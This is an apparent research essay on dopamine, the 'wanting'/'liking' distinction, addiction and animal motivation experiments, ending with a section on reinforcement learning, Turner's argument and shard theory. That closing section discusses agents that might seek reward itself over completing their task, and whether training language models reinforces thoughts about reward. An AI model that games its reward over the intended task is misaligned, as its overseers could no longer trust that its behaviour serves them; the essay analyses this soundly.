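Nobody appears to have measured dopamine release when newly depleted rats first see the salt lever. If dopamine rose as they ran towards it, the disagreement would come from the choice of cue or training. If it did not, the rats' sudden attraction would have to depend on something other than a rise in dopamine, which would count against theories that identify "wanting" with bursts of dopamine.

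Dopamine neurons can respond to a cue whose value an animal has only inferred, so a lack of direct experience does not by itself explain why they did not respond to the salt cue. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca and colleagues taught 14 rats that one sound came before a second, and only later that the second sound came before food. When the first sound then played, the rats went to the food cup and their dopamine neurons fired more than they did for a comparable sound with no link to food. The first sound had never come before food, so the rats must have inferred its value by combining the two things they had learned.

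These rats already knew from experience how good the food was, so they only had to infer that the sound led to it. In the salt experiment, by contrast, the rats knew what the cue led to but had never experienced that outcome as good. The two experiments suggest that dopamine neurons have access to inferences about what will happen, but may not have access to an estimate of how good an outcome will be if the animal has not yet experienced it in its present state.

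### Why dopamine responses to food cues adjust at once

Experiments on hunger seem to contradict this, because in them an animal's response to a cue can change before the cue is paired with the outcome again. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* (2016), Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues measured dopamine in rats choosing between food and sugar water after filling up on one of them. Dopamine responses fell rapidly for the reward the rats no longer wanted. When the rats had filled up on food, responses to sugar water also rose rapidly.

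Robke and colleagues found an immediate drop in rats' dopamine response to a food cue, a five-second tone that came before a pellet. Halfway through each session, the rats had half an hour to eat either the same pellets or their ordinary food, or else received nothing. The drop was clear at the first tone after a meal of pellets, but only at the second after a meal of ordinary food. The dopamine response to the pellets themselves did not fall after either meal, and the response to the tone was back to normal once the tone had again come before a pellet twice.

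The conflict with the salt cue is smaller than it looks, because these rats had already experienced the state they were in. As they filled up on pellets, they tasted pellets while their hunger faded, which is the experience that incentive learning requires. When the rats filled up on ordinary food instead, they did not have this experience that day, and their response adjusted more slowly. But the same rats went through all three conditions on different days, so many of them had already eaten pellets while full. Robke and colleagues themselves suggest that incentive learning may have shaped the responses that Papageorgiou and colleagues recorded.

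In the tone experiment, filling rats up on pellets reduced their response to the tone about as much as filling them up on another food. This is another reason not to treat the food results as a precise recalculation of what the cue was worth. If the rats had worked out the value of the particular food to come, the pellets should have had a greater effect. Robke and colleagues say that Papageorgiou and colleagues also found a general drop in the response to cues, although Papageorgiou and colleagues describe their dopamine changes as selective. The two descriptions may concern different parts of the response. Dopamine could be reacting partly to fullness in general, which would require much less knowledge than revaluing a predicted taste.

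### Byrnes's two routes to a new value

Byrnes's explanation, first published in 2024, begins with two kinds of learned prediction. The first is a general estimate of how well things are going, given what the animal is doing and planning, and corresponds roughly to the value function. The second kind predicts what is about to happen in the body, such as tasting salt, salivating or feeling sick. Byrnes thinks there are hundreds of these bodily predictions, each using far less of the brain than the general estimate.

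The bodily predictions go to innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which also receive information about the body's needs. These circuits contain rules such as "if salt is low and a taste of salt is coming, this is good". This is compatible with Grill's finding that salt tastes good to a salt-depleted rat only if the forebrain is involved, because the hypothalamus is part of the forebrain.

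A new need can change behaviour in two ways. The general estimate may already reflect past experience that drinking sugar water is especially good when one is thirsty. Alternatively, the bodily prediction stays the same, but the innate circuits respond to it differently because the body now needs something else. Byrnes uses the second mechanism to explain why the rats rushed to the salt lever. The lever still made them expect salt, and their innate circuits now evaluated that expectation as good.

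The hungry rats that became thirsty could use neither route. They had no experience that could train the general estimate, and when they thought about pressing the lever, the drink was too far away to produce a strong bodily prediction. Their innate circuits would have assigned a positive value to sugar water, and another part of the brain stored the information that the lever produced it, but the two pieces of information were never combined.

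Byrnes uses a story Dickinson tells about himself to support the idea that bodily predictions have a short reach. Dickinson ate watermelon in Sicily, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and cheerfully set off to find more watermelon. He felt nauseous only when he came close enough to see it, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. On Byrnes's account, Dickinson's general estimate still favoured watermelon, and the prediction of nausea became strong only at close range.

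In January 2026, Byrnes added that he had oversimplified. After gagging, Dickinson would probably have felt his stomach churn at the thought of watermelon, so some human bodily predictions must reach further than the story suggests. Byrnes suggests that several nausea predictors might respond to different signals and train one another, though he still thinks the general estimate usually reaches further. The addition is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since one can explain almost any result by adjusting a particular prediction's reach after the fact.

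It is also unclear how the two routes combine. After at least 50 disgusting mouthfuls, the rats' general estimate for the salt lever should have been strongly negative, and they had no experience that could have corrected it. The innate circuits must have overridden it completely, but Byrnes's post gives no rule for when this happens. Cone's result poses another difficulty. Many theories assume that a sudden improvement in prospects produces a burst of dopamine. If so, the second route should have produced one when the depleted rats encountered the salt cue.

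### How to tell distance from the kind of learning

Dickinson and Balleine explain the same results by a difference between Pavlovian and instrumental learning. They think a need acts directly on Pavlovian responses to cues for an outcome, while actions performed to obtain the outcome depend on the value the animal has learned by experience to give it. Balleine and colleagues add that cues near the outcome also influence nearby actions, which is why flap opening and the last action in a sequence adjust immediately.

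The two explanations make the same predictions for nearly all the experiments so far, because the Pavlovian cues were generally close to the outcome and the actions that failed to adjust were further from it. Byrnes doubts that the experimenter's distinction matters much to the rat. If a rat runs down a corridor because it expects food at the end, he sees no reason to deny that it runs to get food, regardless of the technical definition.

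Repeating the salt lever experiment with a gap of several seconds between the lever's disappearance and the arrival of the salt could separate the explanations. Byrnes does not count the original eight seconds as a delay, because the lever was still out when the salt came and the rat could extend its expectation back to the lever's first appearance. His theory predicts that, with a real gap, rats with normal sodium should still learn to avoid the lever, because the general estimate can bridge the gap. They should keep avoiding it when they first need salt, because the prediction of salt should be too weak to reach the innate circuits.

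If the rats instead ran to the lever as eagerly as before, Byrnes's explanation in terms of delay would be wrong, or at least wrong for salt. A purely Pavlovian explanation could account for this result, because the lever would still be a cue for salt. Rats learn less well across a delay in any case, so the experimenters would first have to confirm that the rats strongly avoided the lever in their normal state. Otherwise, a lack of interest might only show that the rats had never learned that the lever predicted salt.

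The opposite test would use an action that leads immediately to its outcome. Rats could push a single rod left for salt water and right for some other drink, with each drink arriving immediately through a tube in the mouth. The rod would be an equally good cue for both drinks, so attraction to it could not explain a preference for one direction. If newly salt-depleted rats pushed left from the start, their need would have changed the value of an action directly, which would favour an explanation based on distance. If they pushed both ways equally until they had tasted salt in their new state, the result would favour Dickinson and Balleine's explanation.

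Rescorla's experiment comes closest to such a test, and it slightly favours distance, because his rats immediately performed the action whose outcome had come to signal illness less often. But the lever and the chain were separate objects, each associated with its own outcome, so the rats may just have found one of them less attractive.

### What the failures mean for the three readings

The generalization reading fits the results fairly well for actions that are several steps from their outcome. Thirsty rats pressed for sugar water if they had enjoyed it while thirsty before, or if it was dilute enough to resemble the water they had enjoyed. The strict reading still fails, because it cannot explain how a need changes the way rats treat a cue or a flap before they have tasted the outcome in that state.

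The evaluator reading allows for an agent that doesn't value everything its evaluator would approve of, so it is consistent with the thirsty rats ignoring the sugar-water lever. The rats that became ill after drinking sugar water are harder to explain, because they kept performing the first action as often as rats with no reason to dislike the drink. If they expected sugar water, they were working for something their evaluator would now score as bad, and a case like that would refute the reading.

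Tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action, which suggests that the rats connected that action with sugar water. This weakens the reply that they expected plain water because the same actions had produced it for 15 sessions. A better reply is that their evaluator had scored the drink favorably when they earned it, and that its new score depended on an illness whose effect on the taste they had not yet discovered. But this reply saves the interpretation only if past scores count as well as present ones. An animal can then keep working for an outcome that its evaluator used to score favorably, at least until it tastes the outcome again, and possibly for longer once the action has become a habit.

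## How dopamine and drug sensitization separate wanting from liking

Changes to the dopamine system can separate pursuit from pleasure even when an animal knows what it is getting. By contrast, a rat that keeps working for a drink it would now dislike may not know that the drink has become unpleasant. Rats with almost no dopamine enjoy sugar but make no effort to get it, while rats with extra dopamine work harder for sugar without enjoying it more. To learn anything about where goals come from, we have to ask whether each change to the dopamine system created a new goal or strengthened one the animal already had.

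### Measuring "liking" and "wanting" separately

Researchers usually infer how much an animal enjoys something from how much it eats, what it chooses or how hard it works. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, object that these measures cannot separate "liking" from "wanting", because they assume that the two always rise and fall together. (This is Terry Robinson, not Mike.)

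To measure "liking" alone, the experimenter infuses a liquid into the rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat does not have to seek it, and films the rat's face from below. An observer then watches the film in slow motion and counts the rat's facial reactions and body movements. Paw licks count as signs of "liking", while headshakes and flailing forelimbs count as signs of disgust.

Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus makes rats eat avidly without increasing their "liking" reactions, and if anything it increases their disgust, so licking does not seem to show only a readiness to swallow. Morphine in the shell of the accumbens makes rats react more positively to sweet tastes, so the test would probably detect a similar effect of dopamine. The test's main limitation is that it measures only the pleasure of tastes, not of drugs or company.

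"Wanting" is harder to isolate than "liking". A rat may press a lever out of habit, because it expects food, or because a drug has made it restless. The most informative experiments therefore examine how a rat's effort changes when a cue for reward appears.

### Animals with too little dopamine

Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with 6-hydroxydopamine, which destroys dopamine neurons. They aimed at a point where the fibres to the accumbens run close to those to the neostriatum, a neighbouring region involved in action. Most of the rats stopped eating, even with soft cereal in front of them, and the experimenters kept them alive by tube feeding. The analysis covered the 12 rats that ate nothing on their own throughout the tests, which ended 17 days after surgery.

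These rats showed as many "liking" reactions to sugar water as healthy rats did. They showed more of these reactions when the solution was stronger, and they gaped as usual at bitter quinine. On average they had lost 90 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum but only 74 per cent in the accumbens, so the remaining dopamine might have been enough for pleasure. But three of the rats had lost more than 99 per cent in both regions, and all three still showed "liking" reactions to sugar. Three rats is a very small group, but the result would be surprising if dopamine made sugar pleasant.

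The facial reactions might also have become brainstem reflexes that no longer depended on the forebrain. Rats whose forebrain is disconnected still make these faces, but they do not change them after a taste has made them ill. Berridge and Robinson gave eight of the depleted rats a new sweet mixture three times, each time followed by an injection of lithium chloride to make them ill. The rats came to gape at the mixture just as healthy rats did, including the three with almost no dopamine. They had learned a new dislike, which showed that their forebrains were still helping to evaluate tastes.

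In these rats, the evaluator worked almost normally, but pursuit had nearly vanished. The experiment shows that a positive evaluation is not enough to produce a goal, but it provides no evidence about how an animal might acquire a goal without reward.

The evidence from mice that cannot make dopamine is less clear. These mice lack a necessary enzyme in their dopamine neurons and starve unless they receive regular doses of L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. In 2003, Cannon and Richard Palmiter tested such mice after the L-dopa had worn off. The mice began bouts of drinking less often than normal mice, but they still preferred water with sugar or a calorie-free sweetener to plain water.

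This supports the view that "liking" survives without dopamine, but it is a problem for the claim that "wanting" requires dopamine, since choosing sugar water over plain water is a standard measure of "wanting". *Putting desire on a budget* proposes instead that dopamine governs how much energy an animal uses. It cites experiments by John Salamone in which changing dopamine did not affect which food animals preferred when getting it took no effort, but did affect how hard they would work for the food they preferred. On that account, a mouse without dopamine still prefers sugar just as much but rarely makes the effort to get it.

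### Can animals learn about reward without dopamine?

*Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005) discusses an experiment in which mice without dopamine learned where to find food. They should not have been able to do this if dopamine supplies the prediction error from which animals learn what to value. The mice received caffeine, which made them active by a route that does not involve dopamine, and then explored a T-shaped maze with food in it. On a later day, after L-dopa had restored their dopamine, they showed that they had learned where the food was. *Morphine reward in dopamine deficient mice* reports that mice without dopamine also came to prefer a place they associated with morphine, as long as they received caffeine or L-dopa for the test.

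The same laboratory also found evidence for the opposite conclusion. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, Siobhan Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) tried to teach mice to press a lever that produced food and ignore one that did not. With L-dopa, the mice learned as well as normal mice, but with only caffeine they did not come to prefer the lever that produced food.

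The results are compatible if an animal needs dopamine to learn that an action produces a reward, but not to learn where a reward is. This is roughly the difference between instrumental and Pavlovian learning. But the mice in the lever experiment may have learned which lever produced food and lacked the motivation to press it, so the experiment does not show that they failed to learn. The maze experiment avoided this problem by testing the mice after their dopamine had returned.

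### Mice with too much dopamine

Peciña and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, studied mice with a tenth of the usual amount of the protein that clears released dopamine. These mice have about 70 per cent more dopamine between cells in the striatum. They ate 21 per cent more than ordinary mice and weighed about 6 per cent more.

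The experimenters trained both kinds of mice to run down an alley for a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. The mutants needed fewer trials to learn the task. They paused about once per trial on average, compared with about 15 times for ordinary mice, and turned back much less often. The two groups moved equally fast while running, so the mutants were not just better runners. The mutants also explored an unfamiliar chamber more than the ordinary mice did, so they were not less curious.

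Peciña and colleagues then gave the mice three strengths of sugar water. Sweeter solutions produced more "liking" reactions, so the measure was working. The mutants never showed more of these reactions than ordinary mice did, and they showed fewer at the highest strength.

After enough training, ordinary mice reached the cereal as quickly as the mutants. Extra dopamine might therefore have helped the mutants learn faster instead of making them "want" the cereal more, and Peciña and colleagues leave this open. In 2006, Cagniard and colleagues separated the two possibilities by raising dopamine only after the mice were trained. The mice then worked harder at tasks they already knew, so extra dopamine can strengthen a goal after learning. In both experiments, though, the goal was food the mice had already eaten many times, so neither produced a goal without a history of reward.

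### A cue that makes rats work when there is nothing to earn

Psychologists use a test called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer to separate the pull of a cue from the effects of reward. In the version that Cindy Wyvell and Berridge published in 2000, rats first learned that pressing one of two levers produced sugar pellets. In separate sessions, with the levers locked, a light came on for 30 seconds and three free pellets followed. After 50 repetitions, the rats had learned that the light meant sugar, but they had never earned anything by pressing a lever while it was on.

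Before the test, the experimenters injected the shell of the rats' nucleus accumbens with either amphetamine, which increases dopamine, or a drug-free solution. During the test, neither lever produced anything. The light came on every few minutes whatever the rats did, so it could not reward them for pressing.

The light alone made the rats press the sugar lever more. Amphetamine magnified this effect, and at the higher doses the rats pressed nearly four times as much as usual during the light. When the light went off, pressing fell back. The light did not make the rats press the other lever more, with or without the drug. Amphetamine also did not strengthen the light's effect in rats that had received the light and the pellets at unrelated times.

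The light was mounted on the sugar lever, so the rats might have been drawn to the light and pressed the lever by accident. Wyvell and Berridge therefore trained more rats with a tone or a clicking noise from a loudspeaker on the wall. Amphetamine more than doubled pressing during these sounds too. In other rats, the same doses did not increase "liking" reactions to a bittersweet solution and may have reduced them slightly.

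Reinforcement during the test cannot easily explain this. No sugar arrived, and if the amphetamine had directly rewarded pressing, the rats should have kept pressing between lights. A general increase in vigour, which Zhang and colleagues mention as a proposed effect of dopamine, would not explain why the extra effort went to one lever and only while the light was on. In the same year, Dickinson and colleagues found that blocking dopamine receptors had the opposite effect, weakening a food cue's influence on pressing without changing ordinary pressing.

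In 2001, Wyvell and Berridge reported that past exposure to amphetamine was enough to strengthen a sugar cue's effect on rats. They gave rats a series of amphetamine injections, waited, and tested them without the drug in their bodies. The sugar cue made these rats press considerably more than rats without a drug history, although the two groups pressed equally when there was no cue. This lasting increase in a response after repeated exposure is called sensitization.

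Both experiments amplified something the rats had already learned. The lever had produced sugar for two weeks, and the cue had come before sugar dozens of times. The experiments still refute the idea that the "wanting" of a cue is just its stored value, because that value had no opportunity to rise during the test.

### Why the last cue before the sugar gained most

Extra dopamine might also work by exaggerating prediction errors. Tindell and colleagues tested this in 2005 by recording from neurons in the ventral pallidum while rats heard a tone and then, just before each sugar pellet, a click from the feeder. The click added almost no information after the tone, so a prediction error should occur mainly at the tone.

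Without amphetamine, the rats' neurons responded most to the tone. After an injection of amphetamine, or in rats sensitized by earlier injections, the response to the click grew the most. Exaggerated prediction errors should have increased the response to the tone instead. The result fits a signal of how strongly a cue attracts the rat, since attraction usually peaks when the reward is close.

Kyle Smith, Berridge and Wayne Aldridge extended this in 2011. Amphetamine in the accumbens increased the neurons' response to the last cue but not to the taste of sugar, whereas an opioid increased both, along with "liking" reactions. These recordings fit the behavioural results well, but they come from the laboratory that proposed the distinction, and they are from neurons that receive the accumbens's output, not from dopamine neurons. The cues had always come before sugar, so the recordings again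 concern amplification.

### Incentive-sensitization theory

In 1993, Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed that the same process underlies addiction. *Incentive-sensitization and addiction* (Robinson and Berridge, 2001) summarises the theory in four claims. Addictive drugs change the brain in lasting ways. The changes affect systems normally involved in motivation and reward, and make them overreact to drugs and drug cues. Finally, the sensitized systems produce "wanting", not "liking". A person may therefore crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or even less.

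Terry Robinson and Berridge left this core unchanged in their latest restatement, published at the end of 2024. They emphasise that a sensitized dopamine system overreacts when the person meets a cue for the drug or vividly imagines taking it, especially in a place where they have used it before, rather than being overactive all the time. Stress and strong appetites can make the reaction larger. Sensitization can persist for months or years after the last dose, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

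They do not claim that everyone who takes drugs becomes sensitized. Of those who try heroin, 25 to 40 per cent become addicted. Many people take drugs for pleasure, company or relief and later stop.

An older theory holds that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal. Withdrawal clearly matters, but cocaine is addictive even though it causes only weak withdrawal. Another theory treats addiction as a habit, like that of rats that keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Robinson and Berridge reply that people with addictions often have to find new ways of getting money and drugs, which takes more than a fixed habit. This is a good argument against addiction being only a habit, though habits could still contribute to it.

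Critics also pointed out that rats with access to cocaine for six or more hours a day did not seem to become sensitized. Later experimenters found sensitization in such rats 30 days after the last dose, so the short-term effects of heavy use had probably hidden it. Rats that take cocaine in short binges, as many people do, become the most sensitized and work hardest for the drug.

Addiction matters here because, according to the theory, the goal can keep getting stronger after the pleasure has stopped increasing. It is not an example of a goal without reward history, though, because a person with an addiction has long experienced reward from the drug.

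### Evidence from people

Several kinds of human evidence support the separation between wanting and liking. People given drugs or diets that reduce dopamine say they want rewards less but enjoy them as much as before. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate chocolate and vanilla milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they have become apathetic about rewards. In one experiment, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine so low that they called it a placebo, but they would not work for a real placebo.

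Eva Pool and colleagues adapted the cue test for people in 2015. Participants learned to squeeze a handgrip for puffs of chocolate odour, and separately learned that a certain image predicted the odour. Some then went through a stressful procedure. When the image appeared, they squeezed harder than the others but did not rate the odour as more pleasant. This closely matches the findings in rats, and no drug was involved. However, a rating scale may miss small changes in pleasure. Participants had also already learned to associate the image with the odour, so stress amplified an existing goal.

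Other human evidence is less favourable to the separation of wanting from liking. In 2019, Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave people either L-dopa or risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors among others, and played them music. L-dopa increased both the pleasure they reported and the money they would spend on the music, and risperidone reduced both. Dopamine may contribute to the enjoyment of music in a way that it does not for sugar, since much of the pleasure of music seems to depend on anticipation. Still, the result means that we cannot assume findings about rats' facial reactions apply to every human pleasure.

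Brain scans provide the most direct challenge to incentive-sensitization theory. In 1997, Nora Volkow and colleagues gave methylphenidate, a stimulant that raises dopamine, to people who had been addicted to cocaine and to people who had not. The former users released less dopamine in the striatum and reported a weaker high. Diana Martinez and colleagues found a similar reduction with amphetamine in 2007, and the cocaine users who released the least dopamine were the most likely to choose cocaine over money. If a hyperreactive dopamine system drives people to take cocaine, the users should have released more dopamine than the non-users, and those who released the most should have been the most likely to choose cocaine.

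Robinson and Berridge reply that a weak dopamine response may be a result of heavy drug use rather than its cause, because brain cells reduce their dopamine receptors when drugs flood them with dopamine. They add that being in a hospital scanner, where users have never taken cocaine, may suppress a sensitized response. Cocaine users showed an enlarged dopamine response in a study where they prepared the drug with their own equipment, but not in another study where they didn't have the equipment. Similarly, flight attendants who smoke report little craving during a long flight until it nears its end.

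There is also good evidence that drug sensitization occurs in people. Isabelle Boileau and colleagues (2006) gave healthy men three doses of amphetamine within a few days. Another dose two weeks later released more dopamine than the first had, and so did one a year later.

The explanation based on setting is plausible, but it could be used to dismiss almost any negative result. A convincing test would scan the same users with and without their usual cues and check which response better predicted relapse. Until then, the evidence that cues provoke excessive craving is stronger than the evidence that excessive dopamine release causes it.

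### Rats that returned to a painful rod

In all the experiments described so far, the animal pursued something it already liked. Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge (2020) tried to make rats pursue something painful. They put an electrified rod in the rats' cage. After touching such a rod, a rat normally avoids it and often buries it under bedding. The experimenters had made neurons in the central amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, sensitive to light, and they switched on a laser when the rat encountered the rod. These rats repeatedly came back to the rod and shocked themselves. They also pursued a cue they associated with the shocks.

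The obvious explanation is that the laser felt good, or at least acted as a reward. If a rat receives a laser reward worth 3 and a shock worth −2 each time it touches a rod, it gains 1 overall, and even the simplest TD learner would learn to touch the rod. Elliot Valenstein and colleagues faced a similar problem in 1968, when they stimulated rats' hypothalamus. Rats that usually ate during stimulation started drinking or gnawing wood when the researchers took the food away. Stimulation seemed able to attach motivation to almost anything, but hypothalamic stimulation is often rewarding in itself.

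For the amygdala, earlier work by Mike Robinson, Warlow and Berridge (2014) makes this explanation less likely. Rats could press either of two levers for the same sugar pellets, but only one lever also turned on the laser. They chose the laser lever almost exclusively and worked harder for its sugar. When the laser came without sugar, they neither kept working for it nor tried to escape it. In the 2020 experiments, the stimulation did not attract rats to harmless, uninteresting stimuli paired with it, and in a fear-conditioning task it made them more defensive.

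If the laser simply delivered a reward of 3, it should have made a harmless object at least as attractive as a painful one. The controls are therefore strong evidence against a fixed reward from the laser, but they do not rule out every explanation based on reinforcement. The central amygdala contains many types of neurons, and Amelia Douglass and colleagues (2017) found that mice will work to activate one of them. Brief stimulation might also become reinforcing only when combined with an intense event such as a sweet taste or a shock. The rats also had an opportunity to learn, because they became attracted to the rod only after encountering it together with the laser.

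Another possibility is that the shocks hurt less. Hua and colleagues reported in 2020 that activating certain neurons in the central amygdala of mice strongly suppresses pain. The increased fear in the other task makes general numbness unlikely, but a rat could be afraid of a shock and still feel it less.

Researchers could settle much of this by first letting a rat learn, with the laser off, that the rod hurts, and then turning the laser on for the first time when the rat sees the rod from a distance. If the rat ran to the rod before touching it again, neither reinforcement nor reduced pain from earlier touches could explain the approach, and the experiment would closely match the salt lever experiment. For now, the rats' attraction to the rod is the best candidate in this literature for a new goal that the animal's own evaluator would reject, but the stimulation may have taught the rats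 that goal instead of producing it directly.

### Dopamine as a teaching signal

Many neuroscientists think that the main job of dopamine is to teach, and that motivation follows from what the animal has learned. David Redish showed in 2004 how this view could explain addiction without any separate "wanting". Natural rewards stop producing prediction errors once the animal expects them. Cocaine, however, raises dopamine directly, so Redish added a drug term D that expectation cannot cancel:

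δ = the larger of r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, and D alone

If D is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each dose raises the value of taking the drug by at least 0.1, however high that value already is. The value grows without limit, and so does the drug seeking, even if the pleasure stays the same.

Redish's formula implies that cocaine is always better than expected, so a cue that already predicts cocaine should not block learning about a second cue. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 and found that blocking did occur. The simplest version of the theory is therefore wrong, although a drug could still inflate prediction errors to a limited extent.

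Stimulation experiments provide the best evidence that dopamine can drive learning. Stimulating dopamine neurons can undo blocking, and it can also make a meaningless cue attractive. Benjamin Saunders and colleagues (2018) repeatedly turned on a light while stimulating dopamine neurons in rats, without ever giving the rats food, drink or a drug. Rats stimulated in the ventral tegmental area came to approach the light, while those stimulated in the neighbouring substantia nigra moved vigorously in response to it but were not attracted to it.

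The rats approached a light that had never preceded anything good in the ordinary sense. The experimenters had delivered the learning signal directly and left out only the outcome that normally produces it, so this is a clear case of reinforcement, even if one could call it a new goal without reward. It shows that reinforcement can create an attraction without a good outcome to evaluate.

Étienne Maes and colleagues (2020) examined the burst of dopamine that a food cue produces. A new cue that comes before a food cue normally becomes attractive to rats too, but it did not when the experimenters suppressed dopamine activity at the start of the food cue. The food cue could still block learning about other cues, so the rats' expectation of food was intact. The burst therefore seems to act as an error signal from which the rat learns about whatever came before the food cue, as TD theory predicts.

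It is less certain what dopamine causes animals to learn. Melissa Sharpe and colleagues (2020) stimulated dopamine neurons while rats were learning that one event followed another. The rats learned the connection, but the first event did not gain value. In 2025, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues described a second teaching signal in mice that were learning which way to move after different sounds. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum reflected how unexpected a movement was, whether or not it was rewarded, and strengthened the link between the sound and the movement. This signal could not produce learning from reward by itself, but it helped stabilize repeated actions. Dudhabhate and Costa's doubts about the standard theory partly concern this kind of learning.

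The evidence that dopamine teaches is strong, but it does not refute the evidence that dopamine also motivates. A signal that only teaches can change behaviour only after the animal has had something to learn from. It cannot make trained mice work harder as soon as their dopamine rises, or make a rat press four times as much while a light is on and then slow down when the light goes off. Dopamine probably does both, perhaps through different pathways or on different timescales. The dispute is now mostly about how much each role contributes to a given behaviour. Experimenters can often tell by checking whether the effect is present the first time the cue appears.

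### What this means for the three readings

The amplification experiments are all consistent with both the strict and the generalization readings, because the animals pursued sugar, food or drugs that they had already received many times. Saunders and colleagues' results in rats are also consistent with both readings if we count direct stimulation of the learning signal as a reward. The salt lever experiment remains much better evidence against both.

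These results are harder to reconcile with the evaluator reading. It identifies which things an agent values, and in most of these experiments the evaluator rated the sugar positively, but how strongly the animals pursued the sugar did not match that rating. In Mike Robinson, Warlow and Berridge's experiment, rats almost ignored one of two identical sugar rewards. Their evaluator should have scored both equally, so it could not have predicted their choices on its own.

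If the rats expected the shocks and the shocks hurt as much as usual, the rats' return to the rod would refute the evaluator reading. A defender of that reading could reply that the laser had altered the evaluator, but would then need to measure the altered score independently of the rats' approach, for example by their reactions to the shock.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats "wanting" as normally following reward value and notes that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine. This is a fair description of the experiments that used lasers and brain injections, but it is less reassuring about people. Pool's participants had only been stressed, and people who become addicted interfere with their own dopamine systems by taking a drug they liked at first.

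## What reinforcement learning writes into an artificial agent

Dopamine probably both drives learning in animals and increases their motivation at the moment of action. In many artificial agents, reward only drives learning, by changing the parameters that determine how the agent behaves. Once training ends, engineers can delete the reward signal and the agent will behave exactly as before. If such an agent has goals, they must lie in the parameters that reward shaped during training.

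### How reward changes a network

The agent's behaviour comes from a policy, usually a neural network that takes in an observation and gives a probability to each possible action. Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, of which there may be millions. In policy-gradient training, the program draws an action at random according to the probabilities, lets the episode run, adds up the reward that followed, and changes the weights:

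new w = w + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here w is the list of weights, s is the situation the agent observed, a is the action it took, and π(a | s) is the probability the network gave that action. For each weight, the gradient ∇ gives how fast the logarithm of that probability would rise if the weight increased slightly. R is the total reward that came after the action, with later rewards discounted, and α is the learning rate. Ronald Williams published this rule in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

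Suppose an agent stands at a fork with a coin on the left. It has a single weight w, which sets the probability of going left at 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), so at w = 0 it goes left half the time. The gradient of the log-probability of going left is 1 minus the probability of going left, or 0.5. With a learning rate α of 1, a reward of 1 for going left raises the weight to 0.5 and the probability of going left to 62 per cent. A reward of 2 would have raised the weight to 1 and the probability to 73 per cent. If the agent goes right, it gets no reward and the weight stays the same.

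Engineers usually train a value function to predict the reward and subtract its prediction from R, so that an action becomes more likely only if it turned out better than expected. They call the policy the actor and the value function the critic. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method of this kind, also limits how much one update can change the policy.

Reward enters the update rule only as a multiplier. The policy does not receive it as an input, and nothing in the rule requires the network to represent it. An action the agent never tries gets no reinforcement, however much reward it would have brought.

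### Turner's argument

Alex Turner drew a conclusion about goals from this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and Turner thought many researchers had come to expect very capable agents to seek reward for its own sake. He calls such an agent a reward optimizer. Forced to choose between completing its task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task, it reliably takes the reward.

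Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is mostly processing the rubbish, the bin and the robot's movements, so each press strengthens computations about those things. If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it would want to press the button itself, because its decisions come from its existing computations, which are about rubbish. It even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would gradually make it care about buttons and stop putting rubbish in the bin.

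Turner argues that favouring agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training favours whatever goes along with reward just as strongly. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly want other things.

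Some theorems also show that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner answers that these theorems require far more exploration than a real agent could survive. If they applied to people, someone would have to travel across the world to take cocaine simply because the drug was very rewarding.

These replies show that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence that it is unlikely, and one of Turner's own footnotes suggests otherwise. He guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. He adds that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's prediction errors, so this isn't a clear case of seeking reward. But we wouldn't expect that choice from people who had simply learned to want pizza.

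Turner's positive claim is that an agent comes to pursue something that accompanied reward in its past. This is close to the generalization reading but conflicts with the evaluator reading, because the reward function may assign no value to what the agent pursues. Neither Turner nor the critics who have answered him hold the strict reading.

In September 2023 Turner, who publishes as TurnTrout, added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. A second qualification matters more for current systems. In 2022 he had dismissed the idea that an agent might think about reward early in training and have those thoughts reinforced, comparing it to supposing that a robot working in a blue room would think about blue walls. In 2025 he added that he had not understood what pretraining would change. Language models learn to predict enormous amounts of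 human text, so they already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, and he now thinks this training may well reinforce thoughts about reward.

### Shards of value

Quintin Pope and Turner applied the same idea to people in *The shard theory of human values*, a post from September 2022. They define a shard of value as the computations that become active in certain contexts and stem from similar past reinforcement events. CHAI, the research centre where Turner was working, published a summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), which gives the example of someone whose reward system responds when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. After enough such events, the person has something like a friendship shard, which influences decisions when friends are involved and is otherwise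 inactive.

The definition specifies where a value came from but not what it is directed at. A friendship shard could lead someone to befriend a stranger who has never rewarded them, so Pope and Turner's view is also a version of the generalization reading.

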